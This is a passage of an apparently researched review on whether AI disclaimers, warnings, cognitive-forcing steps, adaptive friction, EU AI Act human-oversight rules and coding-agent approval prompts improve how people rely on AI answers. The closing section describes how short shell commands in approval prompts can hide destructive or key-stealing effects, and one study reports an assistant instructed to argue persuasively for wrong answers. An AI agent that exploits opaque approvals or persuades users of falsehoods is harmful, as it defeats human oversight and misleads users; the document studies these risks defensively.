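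Companies also hope that disclaimers will protect them in court. Chen and colleagues point out that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's published model guidelines listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an aim. For medical questions, the guidelines called for disclaimers directing users to licensed professionals. Some laws encourage similar wording. A California law signed in October 2025 bars AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care.

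*Moffatt v. Air Canada* suggests that this protection is limited, because the airline lost even though correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. Air Canada's customer could have compared the chatbot's answer with a more reliable source, and customers who see "Check important info" are expected to do the same. A notice right beside the answer would be a stronger defense than a correct statement on another page, but Blanchard and colleagues mention no such notice in their account of the case, so the ruling doesn't settle how much one would have helped.

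In a later case, according to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), a Munich court ordered Google in May 2026 to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers that had appeared in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The order is preliminary and contested. If its reasoning holds, a notice to readers would be of little use to the publishers, who never chose to rely on the summary. In the United States, it is unsettled whether the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts also covers chatbot answers.

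Courts have been firmer with professionals, and several have held lawyers at fault and penalized them for filing documents with citations that an AI invented. In a Canadian child custody dispute, a court ordered a lawyer who did this to pay costs and audit all their files. By mid-May 2026, one public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations. The risk was widely publicized by then, so many of the people involved had probably heard that chatbots invent citations and still didn't check them.

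Advertising can also undo the effect of a notice. Blanchard and colleagues observe that a company that promotes its AI as reliable encourages customers to treat the answers as already checked. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against some of these promises. In January 2025 it finalized a $193,000 penalty against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

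## Do warnings make people distrust correct answers?

A warning can leave people worse off, because some of the answers it leads them to reject will be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI that combines several types of data, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. In more than two-thirds of those cases (20.8% of all trials), the advice they overrode was correct. A warning that made people override advice more often would help only if enough of the additional advice they rejected was wrong.

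In signal detection terms, unwarranted skepticism shifts a person's criterion towards rejecting advice without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), following earlier work, defines appropriate reliance as having that ability with AI advice and acting on it, so unwarranted skepticism falls short. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The same warning could therefore help a trusting user but make a wary one reject more correct answers.

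### Why caught errors are not enough

A warning can make users reject more wrong answers without making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Suppose it raises the share of wrong answers they reject from 40% to 60%, and the share of right answers they reject from 20% to 37%. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they tell the two apart, is about 0.6 with or without the warning.

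That would be a bad trade for a product that is right 95% of the time. Per 1,000 answers, users would catch ten more of the 50 errors but reject about 160 more correct answers, or 16 for each extra error caught.

Few experiments report the measures needed to detect whether warnings make people distrust correct answers. Of the 18 studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues, only one, by Pak and colleagues, lists sensitivity and response bias among its outcomes.

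### A disclaimer and red highlights

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how people treated both good and bad advice. They recruited 400 people online for two tasks. One task had two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. In the other, people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. About half of the LSAT advice was deliberately wrong.

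The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the advice:

- plain advice, with an answer and an explanation
- the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information"
- the same advice with uncertain words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if below about 61%
- an implicit answer, which argued for an option without naming it, so that readers had to work out which one it supported

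The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The p-values compare each version with plain advice. The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to Bo and colleagues' percentages to give sensitivity and criterion, which they did not calculate themselves.

| Version | Bad advice rejected | Good advice followed | Sensitivity | Criterion |
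|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 66% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 56% (p = 0.05) | 71% (p = 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 62% (p = 0.01) | 52% (p = 0.1) | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 63% (p = 0.002) | 58% (p = 0.2) | 0.53 | −0.06 |

The highlights led people to reject more bad advice than the disclaimer did, so they would rank higher on that measure alone. But people who saw highlights also followed good advice less often, and their sensitivity (their ability to tell good advice from bad) barely rose. Most of the change was in their criterion (how readily they followed any advice), which is the pattern of unwarranted skepticism. With the disclaimer, people rejected bad advice more often and followed good advice slightly more often.

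Bo and colleagues summarize each version by dividing the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. This ratio was 1.17 for plain advice, 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04), 1.54 with the implicit answer (p = 0.09) and 1.35 with highlights (p = 0.2), so only the disclaimer made a statistically significant difference. People followed less of the good advice when it was highlighted, but that drop was not significant. Each group made only about 170 decisions that counted, good and bad advice together, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss or produced an apparent one by chance.

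If the percentages are right, highlighting would be a poor choice for an accurate product. It raised the share of bad advice people rejected by 18 percentage points and the share of good advice they rejected by 14. If both mistakes count equally, highlighting would improve decisions only if more than about 44% of the advice people disagreed with was wrong. If following wrong advice wastes 60 minutes and replacing a rejected answer takes 10, as with the office manager's drafts, the break-even point falls to about 13%. Both thresholds depend on people reacting the same way at other error rates, which Bo and colleagues did not test.

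The highlights were meant as a targeted warning, but they marked words the model had given a low probability, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is false. A model can give a word in a true claim a low probability because several synonyms would fit, and it can give high probabilities to the words of a false claim. People who took the red words for probable errors would therefore have doubted the wrong parts of the answer. This may explain why highlighting did worse than a plain disclaimer, although targeted warnings generally have better evidence behind them.

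### The same measures on a different task

The disclaimer did not repeat its success with the jars. Here, good advice was any number closer to the truth than the person's first guess, and people could follow it partway. If following means moving more than halfway to the AI's number, people given advice without the disclaimer followed 80% of the good advice and rejected 39% of the bad. With the disclaimer, they followed 74% and rejected 47%. Neither change was significant (p = 0.2 and 0.1). Sensitivity works out at 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it. Taken at face value, the disclaimer made people more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

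The implicit answer, which required people to finish the AI's calculation themselves, had the worst results. People rejected 55% of the bad advice, up from 39% (p = 0.007), but also 55% of the good advice, so their sensitivity was zero. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people didn't think the calculation was worth doing. Highlighting made little difference by this definition of following advice, but when following meant adopting the AI's number almost exactly, it reduced the share of good advice that people followed from 47% to 30% (p = 0.02).

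Bo and colleagues compared the ratio for each of three interventions, once on the LSAT and under three definitions of following in the jar task. Only one of those 12 comparisons was significant, and a single p-value of 0.04 among so many is weak evidence. Kıyak and colleagues saw no effect from ChatGPT's own notice, but their trial was too small to rule one out. Unlike that notice, Bo's disclaimer told people to adapt the advice to their problem. It came at the end of the answer, as part of the text. Participants saw it only four times, so the experiment can't show whether any effect would last once people got used to it.

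Participants rated plain advice highest for accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made them. All three interventions lowered the helpfulness ratings, and highlighting also significantly lowered the other two. Highlighting and the implicit answer took people significantly longer, and the implicit answer nearly doubled the relative time they spent on advice in the jar task. The disclaimer added little time. On the LSAT, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one (p = 0.02), so they had little sense of when their doubt was misplaced.

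General warnings did better in an earlier experiment. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) showed 419 people 18 answers written by ChatGPT, of which six were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. One obvious fabrication described something white as "a brilliant shade of neon green". Half of the participants saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the other participants did, but their ratings of the true answers did not differ significantly.

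A company would want this result from a general notice, although the effect was small. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so the notice was justified far more often than it would be on a modern chatbot. Participants also only rated the answers, and lost nothing by doubting a true one. Still, Nahar and colleagues show that a fixed notice doesn't always make people doubt all answers equally.

### Lessons from false news

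Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in news. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment here, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. On a mock Facebook page, participants saw two posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news reports about misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of each type, and a control group saw none of them. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a scale from 1 to 4.

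The table shows the changes in the United States compared with the control group. A dash means no significant change.

| What people saw | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | – |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | −0.10 |
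| Reports on misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Reports that added how rare it is | −0.27 | −0.13 |

These effects are modest. The drops in belief were 0.16 to 0.43 standard deviations for false statements and 0.15 to 0.19 for true ones. In Poland, only the two fact-checks lowered belief in false statements, by 0.21 and 0.29, while four of the six interventions lowered belief in true ones, by 0.13 to 0.16. In Hong Kong, where the sample was younger, none of the interventions had a significant effect.

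Hoes and colleagues also compared how much more accurate people rated true statements than false ones. In the United States, only the two fact-checks widened that gap. In Poland, none did, and ordinary reports on misinformation narrowed it. The US result fits the finding that AI warnings work better when they point to something specific, since fact-checks address particular claims. Even a small loss of belief in true statements matters when most of what people read is true. For someone who reads 19 true statements for every false one, the ordinary reports in the table would reduce total belief in the true statements about 17 times as much as in the false ones.

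These results may apply to chatbots because both kinds of warning are general and don't identify the false item. However, people judging political news have loyalties that they don't have about a delivery date, and the participants had no source document, such as a contract, to check. They also didn't need to use the statements they rated, while people usually ask a chatbot something because they want the answer. In the United States, all of the effects had disappeared a week later, but a chatbot repeats its notice every day, which might renew the doubt or teach people to ignore the notice. The news experiments show that general warnings can make people doubt true information, but they don't give the size of the effect for AI answers.

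In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a warning about what AI can do. They showed some of 897 Canadian adults a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. Participants then judged whether eight news items, half of them AI-generated fakes, showed events that had happened. The odds that people called an item fake were 1.16 times as high after the video (p = 0.019), and the increase was similar for real and fake items.

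Sensitivity was almost the same with and without the video (0.14 and 0.12). The group averages for the criterion moved towards "fake", but not significantly (p = 0.117). Tulin and colleagues thus have good evidence that people became more suspicious, but no evidence that they became more discerning. However, their test of sensitivity was coarse because it used only eight items per person.

### Distrust that changes nothing

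*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments showing that a warning can lower trust in AI without protecting people from a particular falsehood. In the first, participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reflect human biases and can state falsehoods. Others saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article.

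The passage lowered trust but did not significantly lower agreement with the article's claims (p = 0.60), and the standard notice had no significant effect on either. A longer passage in the second experiment again lowered trust and may have slightly reduced agreement (p = 0.07), so general distrust may give some protection.

In the second experiment, a 77-word correction after the article significantly reduced agreement, though its effect was not significantly larger than that of the passage about AI. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it gave the main criticisms of the theory. When people got both the passage and the correction, their agreement was not distinguishable from that of people who had never read the misleading article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who have only a general reason for doubt may lack the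 knowledge to find the flaw in an argument. A chatbot would have to detect that its answer was wrong before it could issue such a correction, and it could then withhold or fix the answer instead.

Spearing and colleagues did not test any accurate articles, so if the passage had reduced agreement, the experiment could not have shown whether readers had become more discerning or had just started to discount anything written by ChatGPT.

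A more detailed interface produced a similar split between trust and behavior among experts. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that breaks an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in scientific papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and points out findings that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used it to revise a 300-word AI draft about Mars exploration, and revised another draft using an ordinary interface with clickable sources.

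| Measure | Ordinary sources | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Share of the draft kept | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

The researchers trusted the AI less but kept just as much of its text. They were told to aim for about 20 minutes per task. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that learning the new interface took effort that might have gone into editing. They also found that the added detail cluttered the screen.

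This drop in trust may well have been justified, since the tool showed people real gaps in the answers. The study measured reliance by counting changed words, whether or not the changes corrected errors. Someone who fixed one crucial number would score as relying on the AI almost completely, far more than someone who rewrote paragraphs that were already sound. The study therefore can't show whether the tool made people better at finding errors. It does show that a company can't conclude from lower trust ratings that people are too skeptical, because they may report more doubt and still accept the same answers.

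### People who trust too much

Some researchers worry more that people will keep trusting an AI that is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. On the fifth, it argued against whatever answer the student had given.

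Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often the assistant changed the student's mind on the fifth question. The first two rows come from separate experiments, while the last two come from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
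|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was right and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was right and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to discount the bad assistant, although it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. Without feedback, an assistant's record made no significant difference to how persuasive it was, including in the last row, where the bad assistant was slightly more persuasive. Students without feedback afterwards rated the bad assistant as wrong more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for the good one), but as with PaperTrail, that awareness didn't show in their decisions.

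In the first two experiments, the instructions told students to think critically and included a general warning that "The advisor may not always be correct." Even after that warning and four wrong answers, 89% of unsure students who got no feedback were still open to persuasion. Jones and colleagues had no group without the warning, so they can't say whether it made a difference. Their assistant was also an extreme case, because it was told to persuade as effectively as possible and allowed to give false information. Companies don't set up ordinary chatbots this way.

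How well students told good arguments from bad depended on what they already knew. On their first question, which they had answered confidently, the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the final questions in the first experiment, which students were unsure about, it changed their minds 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. A general warning gives people no new knowledge about the question, so it can do little to help them tell good arguments from bad.

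The same people can rely too much on AI advice and also be too skeptical of it. In Bo's study, participants given plain LSAT advice followed 56% of the bad advice and rejected 34% of the good. A company that knows only the first figure will want a stronger warning, or no warning if it knows only the second. Either change would reduce one error but increase the other unless it also helped people see which advice was wrong.

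In everyday use, people who learn only from complaints hear about the errors they let through but almost never about the correct answers they rejected. If an office manager sends an AI draft with the wrong delivery date, the supplier will probably complain. If the manager throws away a draft with the right date and writes another, nobody will point out that the first one was fine.

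## Does making people think or check first improve their decisions?

A warning leaves people free to accept an answer at once. An interface can instead make them do something first, such as give their own answer, wait, or ask to see the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, which is one kind of verification friction. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause for a "diagnostic time-out", or have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. It relies on a theory that people make most decisions using quick rules of thumb and reason slowly only when prompted. For example, someone who has found an AI mostly reliable may accept each new answer for that reason, without examining it.

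### The carbohydrate experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with AI advice on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor, choosing each from a list of about ten. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested removing a low-carbohydrate one.

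The researchers tried three kinds of forcing:

- **On request:** the AI's suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
- **Decide first:** the person chose without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

They compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI. The table shows the share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is approximate and is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was wrong on three of every 12 scored questions.

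| Questions | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think first reduced the share who followed it from 64% to 48%. People in the forcing group still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Compared with ordinary explanations, forcing raised performance by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often, so overall performance was almost the same.

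On these figures, people in the forcing groups got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones (their sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and also rejected suggestions more readily (their criterion fell from about 0.5 to 0.2).

Whether that is worth the time depends on the error rate. Suppose a 30-second wait changed the office manager's decisions as much as forcing did here, each wrong draft sent wasted 60 minutes, and replacing a draft took 10 minutes. If 25% of drafts were wrong, the wait would save about 2 minutes per draft and add about 0.9, counting both the wait and the extra correct drafts rejected. If 5% were wrong, it would save about 0.4 minutes per draft and add about 1.

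Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between the two. People who trusted and liked their interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Forcing also helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people both high and low in this trait find the right ingredient to remove. Only those high in it also became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the experiment can't show whether waiting works as well as deciding first.

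### Invented answers about company policy

Making people think or check first did not prevent the harm from invented content in a writing task. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer coworkers' questions about benefits, leave and travel in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. Each of the eight questions came with a policy document, averaging 555 words, and a reply suggested by an AI. Four of the replies were sound, and the other four seemed relevant but had no basis in the document.

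The researchers assigned each participant one kind of forcing and used it on half of the questions. Some participants had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's, and others had to read the document first. A third group saw colored highlights on the sentences that most resembled the AI's reply, which is closer to a warning than to a required step.

The researchers scored each reply on six yes-or-no questions about accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. The average score was 5.77 when the AI's suggestion was sound and 4.34 when it was invented. Forcing did not significantly reduce that gap. Replies written with forcing were slightly better overall, but not significantly (p = 0.079), and with only 34 participants the study could have missed a real benefit. The invented suggestions always came with the same four questions, and those questions may have been harder, which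 would explain some of the drop.

Most people already noticed when the AI's text was invented. They used some of it in only 13% of those replies, compared with 92% when the text was sound, so making people decide first could do little to reduce over-reliance. But 12 of the 34 people used invented text at least once. One of them initially wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the AI's invented suggestion and told the customer to sign up for benefits with a new employer or risk losing some.

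Other participants kept both the AI's false answer and the correct one. For example, the AI said that employees could use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking. One participant copied that sentence and added the correct rule, which required a personal card. A writer can include both statements, whereas people in the carbohydrate task had to choose one ingredient.

Forcing may also have affected how people answered questions without it. On those questions, people who otherwise had to write their own replies first used the AI's text in 61% of cases, compared with 42% for the highlighting group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people tired of the extra work and relied on the AI when they could. They recommend forcing only when the AI is not highly confident.

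### Questions about an AI's plan

For longer jobs, many AI tools show a plan before or alongside the finished work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find mistakes in it. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and a draft based on it. They planted an error in three of the tasks: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a rewrite of meeting minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary.

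One group had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft.

People who answered the question about assumptions missed fewer errors than those who answered the "what if" question (p = 0.008). No forcing group differed significantly from the group that clicked "Proceed". But members of that group also had to rate the draft twice and write feedback, with a possible bonus for quality, so they may have checked more carefully than most users would.

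According to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but an analysis in the appendix seems to contradict this. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the "Proceed" group. The analysis also reverses another raw result, that people did worse on tasks with planted errors, so its statistical model may have been predicting mistakes instead of correct judgments. If so, the appendix would support the abstract. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent and don't explain the reversal, so the question's benefit over no forcing remains unproven.

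Participants found the two questions together more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often prompted participants to go back to the source material. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source. A question like that works by prompting a check, which a 30-second wait may not do.

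### When can people see the error?

Forcing people to think or check first helped most in the carbohydrate task, where the evidence was visible in a photograph. Almost half of the people without AI found the right ingredient, so many of those who saw a wrong suggestion could have rejected it by looking more closely. In the company policy task, people had to read and interpret a document to find the evidence. Finding a missing step in a plan is harder still, because the person has to know what a complete plan would include.

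People have nothing to check some judgments against when they make them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Spending thirty more seconds on a file may not reveal whether a patient will become violent. Similarly, when students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues were unsure about a question, they could not tell the assistant's good arguments from its bad ones.

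The effort of checking matters too. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Forcing people to think or check can raise that effort. Bo and colleagues made people finish the AI's calculation themselves, and some apparently decided it wasn't worth doing.

For the office manager, deciding first could help if they remember agreeing on a date in May. If they have no idea of the date, they will type a guess or leave the box empty, and the AI's "March 14" will look as plausible as before. A step that opened the contract at the delivery clause would help in both cases.

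### Forcing only some people, some of the time

A product can add friction only for people who seem likely to misuse the AI's advice. It can judge this from what the user knows or how much they currently trust the AI.

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested an extra step before people could see a language model's answer. The 100 participants answered 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could click a button to see the model's answer. In the friction group, anyone who had outscored the model on a topic in a short quiz had to click a second button. A message beside it gave both scores and asked whether they really wanted to see the answer.

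Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried the second with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 decisions, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

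The results of both studies are below. The trust study's results cover cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and their trust was in the range shown.

| When the product stepped in | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user had outscored the model on the topic | Required a second click and showed both scores | Fewer requests for AI answers on all four topics, with no significant change in accuracy |
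| Trust was below 5 | Gave reasons for the AI's answer | 13–31% less rejection of correct advice, and 10–19% higher accuracy |
| Trust was below 5 | Showed "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice | No clear benefit |
| Trust was above 8 | Gave reasons the AI might be wrong | 10–23% less acceptance of wrong advice, and 8–20% higher accuracy |
| Trust was above 8 | Made the user wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice | Less over-reliance and higher accuracy |

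People who ask for fewer AI answers don't necessarily make better decisions, though Collins and colleagues see the fall in clicks as a sign of less over-reliance. Accuracy barely changed, and the researchers did not record people's own answers before they saw the AI's prediction. Some participants said they had clicked out of curiosity or to double-check an answer.

The second button never appeared for biology, because nobody outscored the model there, but people in the friction group still asked for fewer biology answers. They also gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy on every topic. Learning that the model was weak at mathematics may have made them doubt it in biology too.

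The quiz had only five questions per topic, so it measured expertise roughly. Someone who would answer 60% of a topic's questions correctly in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of scoring at least 80% on five questions. A product that relied on such a short test would often make help harder to get for people who needed it.

Srinivasan and Thomason have better evidence, because they measured both under-reliance and over-reliance and combined them. Explaining the AI's answer when trust was low reduced under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. Explanations given every time worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy. When the researchers adapted to both low and high trust, the benefits added up. However, each group had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public, and the researchers tested the pauses only on the science questions.

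Everyone in this experiment had to decide first, which is itself a way of making people think. The 10-second pause therefore reduced over-reliance even among people who had already committed to their own answer. The "AI is thinking" message probably failed because it gave doubtful users no new reason to accept the advice. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra thinking.

This would be hard to build into a product. The researchers could not accurately infer trust from how people used the AI, so a product would have to keep asking users to rate their trust, which is another interruption. The participants also learned the correct answer after every decision, but the office manager usually won't.

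People may also be right to distrust an AI. The AI in these experiments was right 64% to 71% of the time, and the explanations supported its answer even when it was wrong. If an AI were usually wrong, the same method could weaken people's justified doubts.

### Human review under Article 14

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will soon require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. The office manager's email assistant would normally fall outside these categories.

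Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, and override or stop it. Developers must also help these people keep in mind that they may come to trust the system's output too much or without thinking, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border work.

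These duties do not apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed Article 14. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

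### Does a required sign-off make review real?

A company could respond to Article 14 of the EU AI Act by having an employee approve every decision the AI recommends, but the approval wouldn't prove that the employee had looked at the case. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes an expert who says that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

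Making reviewers aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough by itself. When Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI, they trusted it less, but the false claims influenced them just as much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on developers' duties and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also question how anyone could enforce a duty to raise awareness. An inspector can confirm that a recruiter attended a training session, but not whether the recruiter thinks about it while reviewing a pile of applications.

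Whether a required check improves decisions depends partly on workload, which the developer usually doesn't control. A recruiter who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, including the time to read the application. A wrong rejection also mostly harms the applicant, not the recruiter. Both conditions make it easy for the recruiter to approve whatever the AI recommends.

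Requiring a second reviewer helps only if the two judge independently. Suppose each reviewer misses half of a face-recognition system's wrong matches. If their misses are unrelated, a quarter get past both. If the same resemblance misleads both, or the second reviewer trusts the first, as many as half get through. The word "separately" in Article 14 therefore matters, but two people who start from the same AI match may still make the same mistake.

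An employer could get better evidence of real review by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The records would show how often the AI changed a reviewer's mind and, where the right answer later became known, whether the change was for the better. Counting overridden recommendations isn't enough, because a reviewer who overrides one in ten may be rejecting the wrong ones. Deciding first would slow each review, and some reviewers would enter a careless answer just to see the AI's. But the employer could use the records to spot reviewers whose first answers were no better than guesses, while a list of approvals wouldn't even show whether anyone had read the applications.

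## Do approval prompts stop dangerous actions by AI agents?

Most of the evidence on approval prompts comes from programmers who use coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run software. These programmers may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, and often see only a line of code for each, whereas a recruiter who signs off on an AI's recommendations can at least read each application.

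### What the prompt shows

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, lines of text that tell a computer to run a program or to copy, change or delete a file. The language model writes the command, and a surrounding program runs it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, normally run without a prompt.

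In Anthropic's documentation, the example prompt for a command that needs approval has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about `npm test` commands, switch to automated review, or say no.

The second option saves a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project. Since `npm test` runs whatever script the project lists as its tests, the rule will still apply if someone changes that script. Claude Code enforces these rules itself instead of relying on the model to remember them, so they can't be lost during a long session as an instruction like Summer Yue's can be.

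Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. Users often had to choose between those prompts and an automated reviewer that gave them little insight or control.

### What a short command can hide

An approval prompt for an email can show the recipient, the text and the attachments, which is nearly everything that matters. But a shell command may only name another program, and its effects then depend on what that program contains.

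*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes the files left over from the last build and then builds the software again. A file in the project, the Makefile, defines what "clean" deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, it deletes only the leftover files, but in the other it deletes the source code and the record of all earlier versions. The command is identical in both, so a programmer can't tell from reading it what it will delete.

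An attacker can hide code in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that relies on a malicious package. The agent asks to run `cargo build`, which looks like an ordinary build, but the package's script reads the key the user uses to log in to other computers.

Long commands can be hard to judge even when they do very little. Zhong and colleagues show an approval prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displayed when a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt contained a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it for the old and new words. It also included an option to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, a command that can edit other files too.

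In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Technical users can judge some of these commands, but other people typically can't. Products show more detail for some requests, such as a before-and-after view of an edited file, but rarely for shell commands.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

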